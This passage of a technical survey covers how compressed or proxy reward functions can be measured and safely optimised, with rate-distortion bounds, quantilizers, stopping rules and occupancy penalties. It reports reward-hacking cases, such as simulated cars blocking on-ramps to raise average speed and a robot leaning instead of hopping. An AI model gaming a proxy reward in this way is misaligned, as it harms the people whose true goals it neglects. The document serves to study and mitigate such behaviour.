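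The number of possible answers makes a guarantee much harder to get. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token answers. If the L2 distance gave them all equal weight, the constant in its regret bound would be around 10²³⁵. Sampling answers from a language model gives more weight to realistic ones, but the distance could then miss a rare answer with a very high score, as EPIC missed the out-of-the-way spot in the maze.

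*A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists EPIC-like distances and STARC among the ways to evaluate reward models. However, no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how well EPIC, DARD or STARC distances predict the loss from training a language model on an imperfect reward model.

The closest evidence comes from two studies of simulated control tasks, both introduced in the section on EPIC. In *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuning reduced the EPIC distance to the true reward from 0.43 to 0.28 on a pole-balancing task, but only from 0.34 to 0.31 on a task where a robot arm reaches for a target. The study covered four tasks, too few to establish how much faster policies learn after a given drop in distance.

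In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, language models wrote reward functions as code. On ten robot-arm tasks, three of the four methods produced rewards at an EPIC distance of about 0.2 from the benchmark's own reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Five rounds of revision generally didn't reduce the distance, which fell significantly in 1 of 40 combinations of method and task and rose in 10. EPIC distance could separate sensible rewards from random ones here, but it couldn't rank the sensible ones by how well they trained a policy.

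The benchmark's reward also didn't fully capture the goal. On tasks where a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl, nine trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but human raters judged the movement of all nine unnatural. So a small distance from such a reference doesn't show that a reward function expresses what people want.

Accuracy on human comparisons can also fail to predict which good reward models will produce better policies. *RewardBench 2* reports results for eight strong reward models from the same family as the policy. Their benchmark scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5, but the policies trained on them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best policy. Because the policies' scores were so close, a distance between reward functions might not have predicted their order either.

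Shang and colleagues make the more basic objection that EPIC, DARD and STARC ignore how reward errors affect training. For a simplified policy, they prove that errors on sufficiently improbable answers barely change the result of a training run of limited length. A distance could still count such an error as serious. Conversely, a change that counts as harmless by these distances can slow training, as the third section showed for shaping. Unless the training program rescales rewards, dividing them all by 100 makes their variance 10,000 times smaller, yet every STARC distance between the original and the scaled rewards is zero. In experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* found that a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance trained a worse policy than less accurate ones. Even a distance of zero therefore doesn't guarantee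 that a language model will learn the goal within its training budget.

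## How many bits a goal needs when some loss is allowed

Once a designer chooses a measure of loss and sets a limit on it, information theory gives the minimum size of a compressed goal. This size depends heavily on the measure. In an environment with 32 states and 4 actions, a code that keeps every comparison between policies accurate to within a tenth of the value range needs more than 300 bits, while a code that only specifies the best policy needs 64.

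### The rate-distortion function

Let X be the true goal, drawn from a known distribution of possible goals, and let X̂ be the compressed goal. If d(X, X̂) is the distortion, the rate-distortion function is

R(D) = min I(X; X̂), where the minimum is over all ways of choosing X̂ from X that keep the average of d(X, X̂) at or below D.

The mutual information I(X; X̂) is the number of bits by which seeing X̂ reduces uncertainty about X. R(D) is the fewest bits that the compressed goal can carry about the true one while the expected distortion is at most D.

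Suppose a robot can do one of eight errands. Its owner values only one of them, at 1, and each errand is equally likely to be the valued one. The distortion is the value the robot loses.

| Average loss allowed | Fewest bits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 2.89 |
| 0.1 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.875 | 0 |

With an average loss of 0.1, the compressed goal specifies the right errand 90% of the time. Someone who sees it still has 0.75 bits of uncertainty about the true goal, so it carries 3 − 0.75 = 2.25 bits of information about that goal. With no bits, the robot has to guess and is wrong seven times in eight.

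These limits are averages that a designer can approach only by compressing many goals together. With a fixed 2 bits for a single goal, a designer can name only four of the eight errands, so the average loss is 0.5. A designer storing thousands of such goals in one file could get the same average loss with about 0.6 bits per goal.

When a robot has a fixed amount of memory, the problem is reversed, and we need to find the smallest distortion that a given number of bits allows. Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022) call this minimum the distortion-rate function in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*.

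### Regret as the distortion

The definition of R(D) doesn't require d to be symmetric or obey the triangle inequality, so a designer can use regret as d. Here regret means the share of the value range that the robot loses by fully optimising the compressed goal.

Regret behaves differently from a STARC distance. Suppose an owner values watering the plants at 1 and the other errands at 0. A designer stores this as plants 1, silver 0.99 and dishes 0. An engineer then shortens the designer's version to silver 1 and everything else 0. The table compares regret with the last section's value-range distance, which runs from 0 to 2.

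| True goal | Compressed goal | Regret | Value-range distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's | Designer's | 0 | 0.99 |
| Designer's | Engineer's | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| Engineer's | Designer's | 1 | 1.01 |
| Owner's | Engineer's | 1 | 2 |

Regret is asymmetric. Replacing the designer's version with the engineer's loses 0.01, but the reverse loses everything. Regret also depends only on the policy the robot chooses, so the designer's version has zero regret even though it values silver almost as much as plants. If the designer had stored silver as 1.01 instead of 0.99, the regret would have jumped from 0 to 1, while the distance would have risen only from 0.99 to 1.01.

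Regrets also don't add up across successive compressions. The two steps lose 0 and 0.01 separately, but 1 together. The distances do add up, and their sum of 2 correctly indicates that the loss could be large. An engineer who measures regret therefore has to compare each new version with the owner's goal, because comparing it with the previous version doesn't show how much has been lost in total.

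A similar problem arises when a designer gives several possible goals the same codeword. Walsh (2026), in *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression*, points out that it may be acceptable to merge a first case with a second, or the second with a third, while merging all three loses too much. The designer therefore has to calculate the loss for the whole group rather than for each pair.

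For example, suppose two owners are equally likely. One values plants, dishes and silver at 10, 7 and 0, and the other at 0, 7 and 10. If both share a codeword, washing the dishes is the best errand and loses 3 with either owner. Storing one owner's goal for both would lose 5 on average. With regret as the distortion, the best compressed goal may give the highest value to an errand that no possible owner values most.

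For larger problems, a standard method called the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the best trade-off by repeating two steps. It first calculates how often the current code recommends each action a, written q(a). It then gives each action a new probability under each true goal, proportional to

q(a) · e^(−β · regret of a).

A larger β penalises regret more heavily and uses more bits. Running the algorithm for many values of β traces the whole curve R(D).

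### A task with 32 states and 4 actions

Skalse and colleagues tested their distances on environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The full reward table has 32 × 4 × 32 = 4,096 entries, or 131,072 bits at 32 bits each. If the environment is fixed, only 32 × 3 = 96 dimensions of the reward affect preferences between policies.

Suppose the designer wants a list of goals, or codebook, in which every possible goal is within a value-range distance of 0.1 of some entry. The robot then stores only that entry's number. Since this distance is an upper limit on relative regret, a switch that the stored goal favours can lose at most a tenth of the value range.

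To show that such a list exists, let the designer add goals one at a time, each at least 0.1 from all the earlier ones, until no more fit. Every possible goal is then within 0.1 of the list. Now draw a ball of radius 0.05 around each entry. The balls don't overlap. After rescaling, every goal is at distance 1 from the centre of the space, so all the balls lie inside a larger ball of radius 1.05. In 96 dimensions, volume grows as the 96th power of the radius, so the list has at most

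(1.05/0.05)⁹⁶ = (1 + 2/0.1)⁹⁶ = 21⁹⁶

entries. Numbering them takes 96 × log₂ 21, or about 422 bits.

Volume also gives a lower limit on the size of the list. Every point between 0.9 and 1 from the centre is within 0.1 of some rescaled goal, and therefore within 0.2 of an entry. These points fill almost all the volume of the unit ball, so the list needs at least about (1/0.2)⁹⁶ = 5⁹⁶ entries, or 223 bits. A thinner shell, between 0.999 and 1, contains only 9% of the volume, but each of its points is within 0.101 of an entry, which raises the limit to 314 bits.

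| Largest distance allowed | No code can use fewer bits than | Always enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93 | 223 |
| 0.1 | 314 | 422 |
| 0.01 | 630 | 735 |

Making the tolerance ten times smaller adds a little over three bits per dimension. The number of bits has no upper limit as the tolerance shrinks, because storing every preference exactly would take infinitely many.

Specifying an optimal policy takes only 64 bits, because some deterministic policy is always optimal and choosing one of four actions takes 2 bits in each of the 32 states. This policy has zero regret, whereas a 422-bit description of the goal still allows some loss.

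The gap is even wider for a one-off choice among 1,000 outcomes. Naming the best outcome takes 10 bits. Rounding every utility to the nearest tenth keeps the value-range distance within 0.1, but takes about 3.5 bits per outcome, or 3,459 bits in total.

### What the extra bits buy

The 422-bit code ranks all the other policies. If one of the robot's actions stops working, the 64-bit code has no replacement for it, but a robot with the 422-bit code can search its remaining policies for the one the stored goal ranks highest. The value of that policy is below that of the best remaining policy by at most a tenth of the original value range.

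Rankings also matter when people combine their goals. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) surveys how many bits each voter must report for a group to choose a good option. With m options, each voter must report roughly m/d bits, ignoring logarithmic factors, to keep total welfare within a factor d of the best possible. For 1,000 options and a factor of 10, that is about 100 bits. Naming a favourite takes only 10 bits, but the group can't tell from favourites alone which compromise would suit everyone.

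Either code can fail if the environment changes, because the best policy may then be different and the longer code omits how rewards vary between possible next states. Keeping that information and removing only shaping leaves 4,064 dimensions before scaling, instead of 96. At the same 4.4 bits per dimension, the goal would take almost 18,000 bits. Even that wouldn't guarantee a small relative regret in every environment, because rewards that matter a lot in one may hardly affect the value range in another.

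The 422 bits also exclude the discount and the transition function, which the robot needs to turn a codeword into preferences between policies. The transition function has 32 × 4 × 31 = 3,968 independent probabilities. The robot also needs a rule for generating the codebook, because the codebook itself is far too long to store. The volume argument proves that a good codebook exists but doesn't supply a practical one. With the policy code, the robot needs none of this because it just looks up its action, but the designer has to solve the task beforehand.

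### Goals with a pattern

The counts for 32 states treat all possible goals alike. A goal with a simple pattern can have a much shorter description, and people seem to take advantage of this. In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2025) taught participants which keys to press by showing them a "goal" figure after a correct response and a "nongoal" figure after a wrong one. The eight figures varied in shape, colour and fill. In some blocks a single feature, such as being filled in, identified the four goal figures, while in others participants had to consider all three features.

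There are 70 ways to choose four figures out of eight, so naming an arbitrary set takes 6.1 bits. Only six of these sets follow a single-feature rule, and naming one of them takes 2.6 bits. The 51 participants in the analysis learned the keys significantly better when a single-feature rule applied, although both kinds of block had the same number of goal figures and showed them equally often. The experiment supports the idea that people compress goals, but Molinaro and Collins leave open how the brain does it.

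Computer scientists have proved how much compression is possible for some patterns. *Faster and Simpler Sketches of Valuation Functions* (Cohavi and Dobzinski, 2014) studies an owner who values bundles of n items. With 100 items there are about 10³⁰ bundles, too many to list. The paper assumes that extra items never reduce a bundle's value and that each item adds less value when the owner already has more items.

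The compressed version stores the value of each single item and a collection of groups whose items are valuable together. It estimates a bundle's value from its best single item or its largest overlap with a stored group, whichever gives more. The number of bits grows only as a power of n, the number of items. For every bundle, the estimate v̂ satisfies v/α ≤ v̂ ≤ v, where v is the true value and α is about √n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

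This limits the loss from full optimisation. If S is the bundle with the highest estimate and T is the truly best one, then

v(S) ≥ v̂(S) ≥ v̂(T) ≥ v(T)/α.

For 100 items, α is about 10, so the robot is guaranteed only about a tenth of the best value. Cohavi and Dobzinski cite a proof that no method with a similar limit on its length can guarantee a factor much below the cube root of n for all such goals, which is about 4.6 for 100 items, ignoring constants. A huge table can therefore be reduced to a manageable size when the goal has diminishing returns, but some of these goals have no accurate short version.

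### What researchers have compressed

Most research that uses regret as a distortion compresses something other than a goal. Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, study bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions whose average rewards it has to learn. They compress the agent's knowledge of the problem into a single action, and their distortion is the regret from taking that action once.

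In one example, there are K actions, with rewards spread randomly between 0 and 1. Identifying the best action takes log₂ K bits, which is 20 bits for a million actions and grows without limit as K increases. But an agent could settle for the first action on the list whose reward is within 0.1 of the best. Each action has about a one in ten chance of qualifying, so the agent usually finds one early, and specifying it takes 4.7 bits on average, however long the list. The loss is never more than 0.1, though the codeword may be longer if the first qualifying action comes late in the list.

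Accepting a good enough action instead of seeking the best one can also speed up learning. With unlimited actions and a discount factor of 0.99, an algorithm that seeks the best action loses a total of 50 in expected discounted reward because it keeps trying new actions. The version that accepts a good enough action loses at most 10.

Russo and Van Roy come closer to compressing a goal in the case where the reward is a weighted sum of p features whose weights the agent doesn't know. They prove that keeping the average loss to D takes at most (p/2) log₂(1 + c/D²) bits, where c depends on the spread of the weights and the range of available actions. With 96 features, c = 1 and D = 0.1, this is about 320 bits. But those bits describe which action to take, so they may not be enough to rank the other actions.

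Arumugam and Van Roy, whose work on deciding what to learn appeared in the first section, also compress the environment into an action. Their agent uses the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to recalculate its target as it learns. *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (2021) generalizes their approach to any target that depends on the environment and any distortion measure. A compressed reward function would fit this definition, but they don't study one.

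In *Between Rate-Distortion Theory & Value Equivalence in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam and Van Roy (2022) went on to compress a whole model of the environment, including both rewards and transition probabilities. They measure distortion by comparing what the true and compressed models predict for one step of reward plus the value of the next state, and taking the largest squared difference over the states, policies and value functions that matter for planning. *Deciding What to Model* (2022) uses this measure to bound the loss from planning in the compressed model over an episode of H steps. On average, the values of the best policy and of the policy the agent follows each differ between the two models by at most H√D, so the total loss is at most 2H√D. With 100 steps, guaranteeing an average loss of at most 1 requires D to be at most 0.000025.

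Their example of a task worth compressing combines many smaller tasks, the nth of which gives a reward of at most 1/n per step. With 1,000 smaller tasks, an agent that models only the first 100 loses at most 31% of the maximum total reward. Leaving out the other 900 saves bits on both rewards and transitions, so the example doesn't show how many bits the goal alone needs.

Walsh's rate-regret function compresses an internal state of evidence into an action. Two states can share a codeword without loss exactly when they have the same best action. If the best action is always unique, the minimum number of bits for zero regret is the entropy of that action, which measures how unpredictable it is before the agent sees the evidence. Walsh notes that this covers only one decision at a time. Evidence that doesn't affect the present action may still be worth storing for later ones.

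Engineers have applied the same approach to the parameters of a utility function. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Decision-Oriented Communications*, consider a radio transmitter that has to choose its power levels from only a rough description of its channels. Their algorithm starts with a short list of possible decisions. It assigns each parameter setting to the listed decision with the highest true utility, replaces each decision with the best one for the settings assigned to it, and repeats both steps.

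Two channels with two power levels each allow only four decisions, so 2 bits are enough however precisely the transmitter could measure the channels. Zou and colleagues found that a very rough description works well for maximising the total data rate, but that energy efficiency is more sensitive to errors. Their parameters describe radio conditions rather than preferences, but a designer could run the same algorithm on a collection of possible goals, with policies as the decisions.

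Error in the decision can be a misleading measure of the value lost. *Task-Oriented Quantization for Quadratic Scheduling* (2026) finds that the squared error in the best action is exactly equivalent to the lost value only when the loss is quadratic and rises equally fast in every direction.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

The rate-distortion function limits only the average loss, so a code can meet the limit and still sometimes lose everything. In the example with eight errands, an average loss of 0.01 means a 1% chance of total loss, since every wrong errand is worth nothing. Tolerating that chance saves only 0.11 bits. To rule out a total loss, the designer needs all 3 bits, because a shorter fixed-length code has too few codewords to give each errand its own.

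Walsh proves a limit on how often an agent can make large errors. If the expected regret is ε, the probability that the best action is better than every alternative by at least m and the agent fails to choose it is at most ε/m. For an expected regret of 1% of the value range, the agent makes mistakes that must lose at least a tenth of the range no more than 10% of the time, and mistakes that must lose the whole range no more than 1% of the time.

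An average loss can also bound the worst case, but only if no possibility is too rare. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) compresses states and actions and shows that the largest distortion at any state is at most the average divided by the probability of the rarest state. The same argument works for goals. If a thousand goals are equally likely, an average regret of 0.0001 guarantees a regret of at most 0.1 for each. If one goal has a probability of one in a million, a code could have a regret of 1, the maximum, on that goal and still have an average regret of only 0.000001.

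Arumugam and Van Roy's distortion for models combines both approaches by taking the largest error within each environment and then averaging these errors over the environments that the agent considers possible. A compressed model can therefore be badly wrong about an unlikely environment.

The number of bits the designer saves by accepting an average depends on which goals are likely. If a few simple goals account for most of the probability, giving them short codewords and neglecting the rest saves many bits. If goals are spread evenly over all 96 dimensions, accepting an average saves very few. By the volume argument, a codebook that covers only half of the goals still needs at least 313 bits, compared with 314 for all of them.

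The distortion measure doesn't have to be proportional to regret, so a designer can also use it to limit the chance of a disastrous loss. Suppose any regret above a fifth of the value range counts as a distortion of 1,000. Keeping the average distortion below 0.01 then keeps the chance of such a loss below one in 100,000.

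## How far a compressed goal can safely be optimised

The bounds in the earlier sections hold however hard an agent optimises the compressed goal, so they have to allow for an agent that finds the goal's worst error. An agent that optimises less thoroughly is less likely to find that error, so a designer can get a guarantee for such an agent from a weaker measure, such as the average error over ordinary behaviour.

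### Choosing at random from the top options

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent of this kind, called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution over options, such as how often a person would choose each one. It ranks the options by the compressed goal, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution and picks at random from that fraction. With q = 1 it copies the base distribution, and as q shrinks it approaches full optimisation.

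Let D(a) be the probability of option a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Keeping a fraction q of the distribution and rescaling it to add up to 1 multiplies each probability by at most 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. For any cost c(a) that is never negative,

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

With q = 0.1, the expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, even if the compressed goal leaves this cost out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, adds that quantilizing is the best strategy that keeps to this limit.

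In the second section's example, a compressed goal was exact for 999 outcomes but overvalued the worst one, X. A full optimiser always picks X and loses all the available utility. Suppose all 1,000 outcomes are equally likely under the base distribution. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 then chooses evenly among the 100 outcomes that score highest on the compressed goal, so it picks X one time in a hundred, which lowers its expected utility by about 0.01.

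| q | Chance of choosing X | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.94 |
| 0.045 | 2.2% | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0 |

A designer who doesn't know about X can't tell that the best q is about 0.045, but can still limit the loss. If the mean absolute error under the base distribution is e, the error under any strategy within the quantilizer's limit averages at most e/q, because the coverage constant K from EPIC's regret bound is at most 1/q for such strategies. The quantilizer therefore loses at most 2e/q compared with the best of them. Here e is about 0.001, so the loss is at most 0.02. The same average error did not help predict the loss from full optimisation.

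The designer has to average the absolute sizes of the errors, so that errors in opposite directions don't cancel. Suppose a compressed goal overvalues one outcome by 100 and undervalues another, equally likely, by 100. The average error is zero, but with q = 0.1 a quantilizer may choose the first outcome ten times as often as the base distribution does and never choose the second. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that if errors can be of any size in both directions and the designer knows only their average, only copying the base distribution has a guarantee.

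Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks by training programs to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In one task, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the compressed goal rewarded it for leaning forward. The quantilizers got more true reward than full optimisers in all three tasks. They did substantially better than programs that imitated all the demonstrations only in the hopping task, and only with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse in the other two, including a pinball game, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. That guarantee assumes an exact quantilizer, but these programs learned an approximate one from a few hundred or a few thousand examples.

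Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee. Suppose a disaster requires two wrong choices, and a person makes each independently one time in a hundred, so they cause the disaster once in 10,000 attempts. A robot that quantilizes each decision separately with q = 0.1 may make each wrong choice one time in ten, so it may cause the disaster once in a hundred attempts, 100 times as often as the person. Over n decisions this factor can reach 1/qⁿ. Quantilizing whole plans limits the factor to 1/q, but then the robot has to rank whole plans.

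MIRI notes that quantilizers also behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences. The average cost under the base distribution is then already high, so a limit of ten times that cost offers little protection.

### Why true return can rise and then fall

In the table above, true utility rises as the robot optimises harder, then falls. Karwowski and colleagues explain how this happens in sequential tasks by treating policies as points in a polytope and goals as arrows. Suppose an optimiser starts inside the polytope and always moves in the direction that raises the compressed goal's return fastest. At first it moves straight along the compressed goal's arrow, which also raises true return if the true goal's arrow is less than 90 degrees away. When the optimiser reaches a face of the polytope, it has to turn and slide along the face, which may lower true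 return.

In a small example with the three errands, the true values of plants, dishes and silver are 10, 7 and 0, and a compressed goal assigns them 6, 10 and 0. Subtracting each list's average from its values leaves an angle of about 40 degrees between the two goals. The robot starts by choosing all three errands equally often.

| Stage | Plants | Dishes | Silver | Compressed return | True return |
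|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| Robot stops polishing silver | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0 | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| Full optimisation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 7 |

Both goals rank silver last, so true return rises while the robot is giving up silver. After that, the robot can only trade plants for dishes, and the goals rank those two differently.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that the compressed return gained per unit of distance never increases along such a path. If a later step were steeper than an earlier one, the optimiser could have gained return faster from the start by moving straight towards the end of the later step. Each turn therefore takes the path further from the direction of the compressed goal's arrow, which makes a fall in true return more likely as optimisation continues.

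True return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the paper's 30,400 tests, which used small grids, trees and randomly generated environments. Each compressed goal was a mix of the true reward function and a second random one, and more random policies represented weaker optimisation. The fall tended to be larger and to begin earlier when the angle between the true and compressed goals was larger. Because the rewards were random, the 19.3% figure doesn't show how often a fall would occur with goals that a designer had compressed carefully.

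### A stopping rule based on distance

If the designer knows that the true goal's arrow is at most an angle θ from the compressed goal's arrow, they can stop training before true return might fall. Suppose the next training step would change the policy in a direction at an angle φ to the compressed goal's arrow. That direction is at most φ + θ from the true goal's arrow, so the step can't lower true return if φ + θ is no more than 90 degrees.

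The designer can't measure φ + θ against the true goal, but can calculate φ from the compressed return J₁. If r₁ is the compressed goal's arrow and ‖r₁‖ its length, the step is safe when

[J₁(B) − J₁(A)] / ‖η_B − η_A‖ ≥ sin θ · ‖r₁‖,

where η_A and η_B are the occupancy measures of the two policies. If the left side is smaller, some goal within θ of the compressed one would lose by the step, so no less cautious rule is safe for every possible true goal.

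In the errand example, the compressed goal's arrow has a length of 7.1. Trading plants for dishes gains 2.8 per unit of distance, which is 0.40 of that length. This is less than 0.64, the sine of 40 degrees, so the robot should stop before making the trade. Stopping there keeps the true return at 8.1 instead of letting it fall to 7. If the designer knew the angle was at most 23 degrees, which corresponds to a standard STARC distance of 0.2, the robot could safely continue.

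Karwowski and colleagues prove that the policy where this rule stops has the highest worst-case true return of any policy along the path. They also give a formula for the best worst-case policy in the whole polytope. The formula takes the compressed return and subtracts a penalty for the part of the occupancy measure at right angles to the compressed goal's arrow.

This caution can reduce the true reward obtained. If the true values in the example were 6, 10 and 0, stopping early would yield 8.5 instead of 10. In the experiments, the rule prevented the fall in true reward in every case, but it also gave up a lot of true reward. The average loss ranged from about 10% in random environments to 44% in grids with a cliff. Losses varied widely between runs, and half of the runs in random environments lost almost nothing. Losses were also smaller when θ was small. Karwowski and colleagues conclude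 that the method is most useful when avoiding a fall in true reward is essential.

### Staying close to a known policy

A designer may know how well a compressed goal matches the true one only for familiar behaviour. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give the example of a few self-driving cars that help manage traffic. When people drive normally, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys, so speed seems a reasonable goal. But cars trained to maximise average speed block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moves freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

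They measure the match by r, the correlation between the true and compressed rewards over the states and actions that a base policy visits. To limit how far a new policy π departs from the base policy, they use the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures, scaled so that each adds up to 1:

χ² = Σ (μ_π − μ_base)² / μ_base.

Let u be the true reward and v the compressed one, each shifted and rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. Then v − ru has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from the base policy to π can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The average of v − ru under π is therefore at most √((1 − r²)χ²), and rearranging gives

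E_π[u] ≥ (1/r) · (E_π[v] − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

The left side is the improvement in true return over the base policy, measured in standard deviations. The agent can't maximise this directly, but it can maximise the right side. If the right side is above zero, the new policy has a higher true return than the base policy.

For the goal that overvalues X, r is 0.994. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a χ² of 9, and the bound guarantees an improvement of at least 0.36 over the base distribution's average of 0.50. The actual improvement is 0.44. Always choosing X has a χ² of 999. The bound then allows a loss of 0.50, and the actual loss is almost exactly that large.

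Because the correlation uses raw rewards, potential shaping can make an equivalent goal look like a poor match. A designer can avoid this by applying the bound to canonical forms of the rewards, such as those used for STARC.

Developers of language models already penalise departures from a starting model, usually with the KL divergence, which depends on the logarithm of how much more often the new model gives each answer than the starting model does. In the example with X, the KL divergence rises only from 2.3 for the quantilizer to 6.9 for always choosing X, while √χ² rises from 3 to 32. A KL penalty that allows the quantilizer may therefore also allow full optimisation.

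The usual penalty also compares policies by their action probabilities, not by the states those actions lead to. This makes no difference for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but small changes in action can add up over a longer task. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy had similar action probabilities, but it left the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost all penalties based only on action probabilities fail to guarantee an improvement in true return.

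They compared penalties in five tasks. The table gives median true returns over five runs, in thousands for traffic and diabetes. Higher is better. For the chatbot, a large reward model served as the true goal and a smaller one as its substitute.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
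| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every policy trained without a penalty did worse than the base policy, while every policy trained with the χ² penalty on occupancy did better. However, the researchers chose the strength of each penalty by looking at true returns, which a designer may not be able to do. The pandemic results also show that staying close to a mediocre policy limits improvement, since training on the true goal did far better than training with any of the penalties.

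The bound can also be too low to be useful. For any correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task where another policy is better under both goals, but no policy raises the bound above zero.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, replace this bound with the exact worst case. Any true goal with correlation r consists of r times v plus √(1 − r²) times a part that is uncorrelated with v. In the worst case, this second part counts directly against the policy's departure from the base policy, which gives an improvement of

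r · E_π[v] − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E_π[v]²).

For the quantilizer in the example, this raises the guaranteed improvement only slightly, from 0.358 to 0.367. In experiments on five tasks, policies trained with the new formula had better worst-case returns than those trained with the earlier method. This is partly expected because the new method optimises the worst case directly. The policies also had higher and steadier average returns when the researchers varied the correlation between the goals.

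### What the designer has to know

Each method needs some information about the true goal. The table applies the methods to the goal that overvalues X, starting with all 1,000 outcomes equally likely.

| Method | What the designer must know | Chance of choosing X | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full optimisation | Nothing more | 100% | 0 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Average error or cost under the base distribution | 1% | 0.94 |
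| Stopping rule | Largest possible angle to the true goal, here 6.3 degrees | 0.9% | 0.92 |
| χ² penalty | Correlation under the base policy, here 0.994 | 1.4% | 0.94 |

A designer who is compressing the full goal to save memory can calculate any of these numbers before discarding the original. Storing the angle or the correlation alongside the compressed goal adds only one number, although that number may be wrong if the environment changes.

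When nobody can write down the true goal, the designer has to estimate how far the compressed goal is from it. Karwowski and colleagues suggest basing the estimate on how much data the compressed goal was learned from, or on expert judgements of the true reward. If the estimated angle is too small, the stopping rule may give no more protection than ordinary training.

Rare errors make such estimates unreliable. If experts judge a random sample of 100 outcomes, they will probably miss X, as in the second section's accuracy test. The estimated correlation is then 1 and the estimated angle is 0, so neither the penalty nor the stopping rule restrains the robot, and it chooses X. Even a sample of 3,000 misses X 5% of the time. The designer can assume a lower correlation than the one measured. Liu and colleagues treat r as a setting that trades performance for caution. But an error that nobody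 has seen could be any size, so the designer can't tell much from the sample about how low to set r.

A designer needs less information to use a quantilizer, because they only have to recognise a disaster, not state the whole goal. If people have made 3,000 similar decisions without a disaster, the designer can be about 95% confident that the disaster rate is below one in 1,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would then cause disasters in fewer than one in 100 decisions. This reasoning assumes that the robot faces the same kind of decision and that the harm from one decision doesn't depend on the others.

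Another approach is to improve the compressed goal during training. Karwowski and colleagues outline a method that pauses training whenever the next step might lower true return, to get a more accurate goal with a smaller bound on the angle. They prove that the method reaches the best policy if the angle shrinks towards zero, but this assumes a source that can always supply a better goal and a correct bound.

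Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use human comparisons to correct a compressed goal without assuming a known distance between reward functions. They point out that divergence penalties rely on a reference policy that already performs well, and that such a policy may not exist. Their method trains a policy on the compressed goal, asks people to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, and learns a correction to add to the rewards. When a comparison contradicts the compressed goal, the method tries to lower the reward for the worse behaviour before raising the reward for the better one. It then trains a new policy on the corrected rewards and collects more comparisons.

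This method looks for errors where optimisation leads, so it would find X in the first round. Naming X takes about 10 bits, and once the robot also stores a corrected value for it, full optimisation loses nothing. On tasks designed to have misleading rewards, the method matched or outperformed the alternatives and needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward function from scratch. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues generated the comparisons from the true rewards, so the results don't show how well the method works when people make the comparisons and sometimes fail to notice what went wrong.
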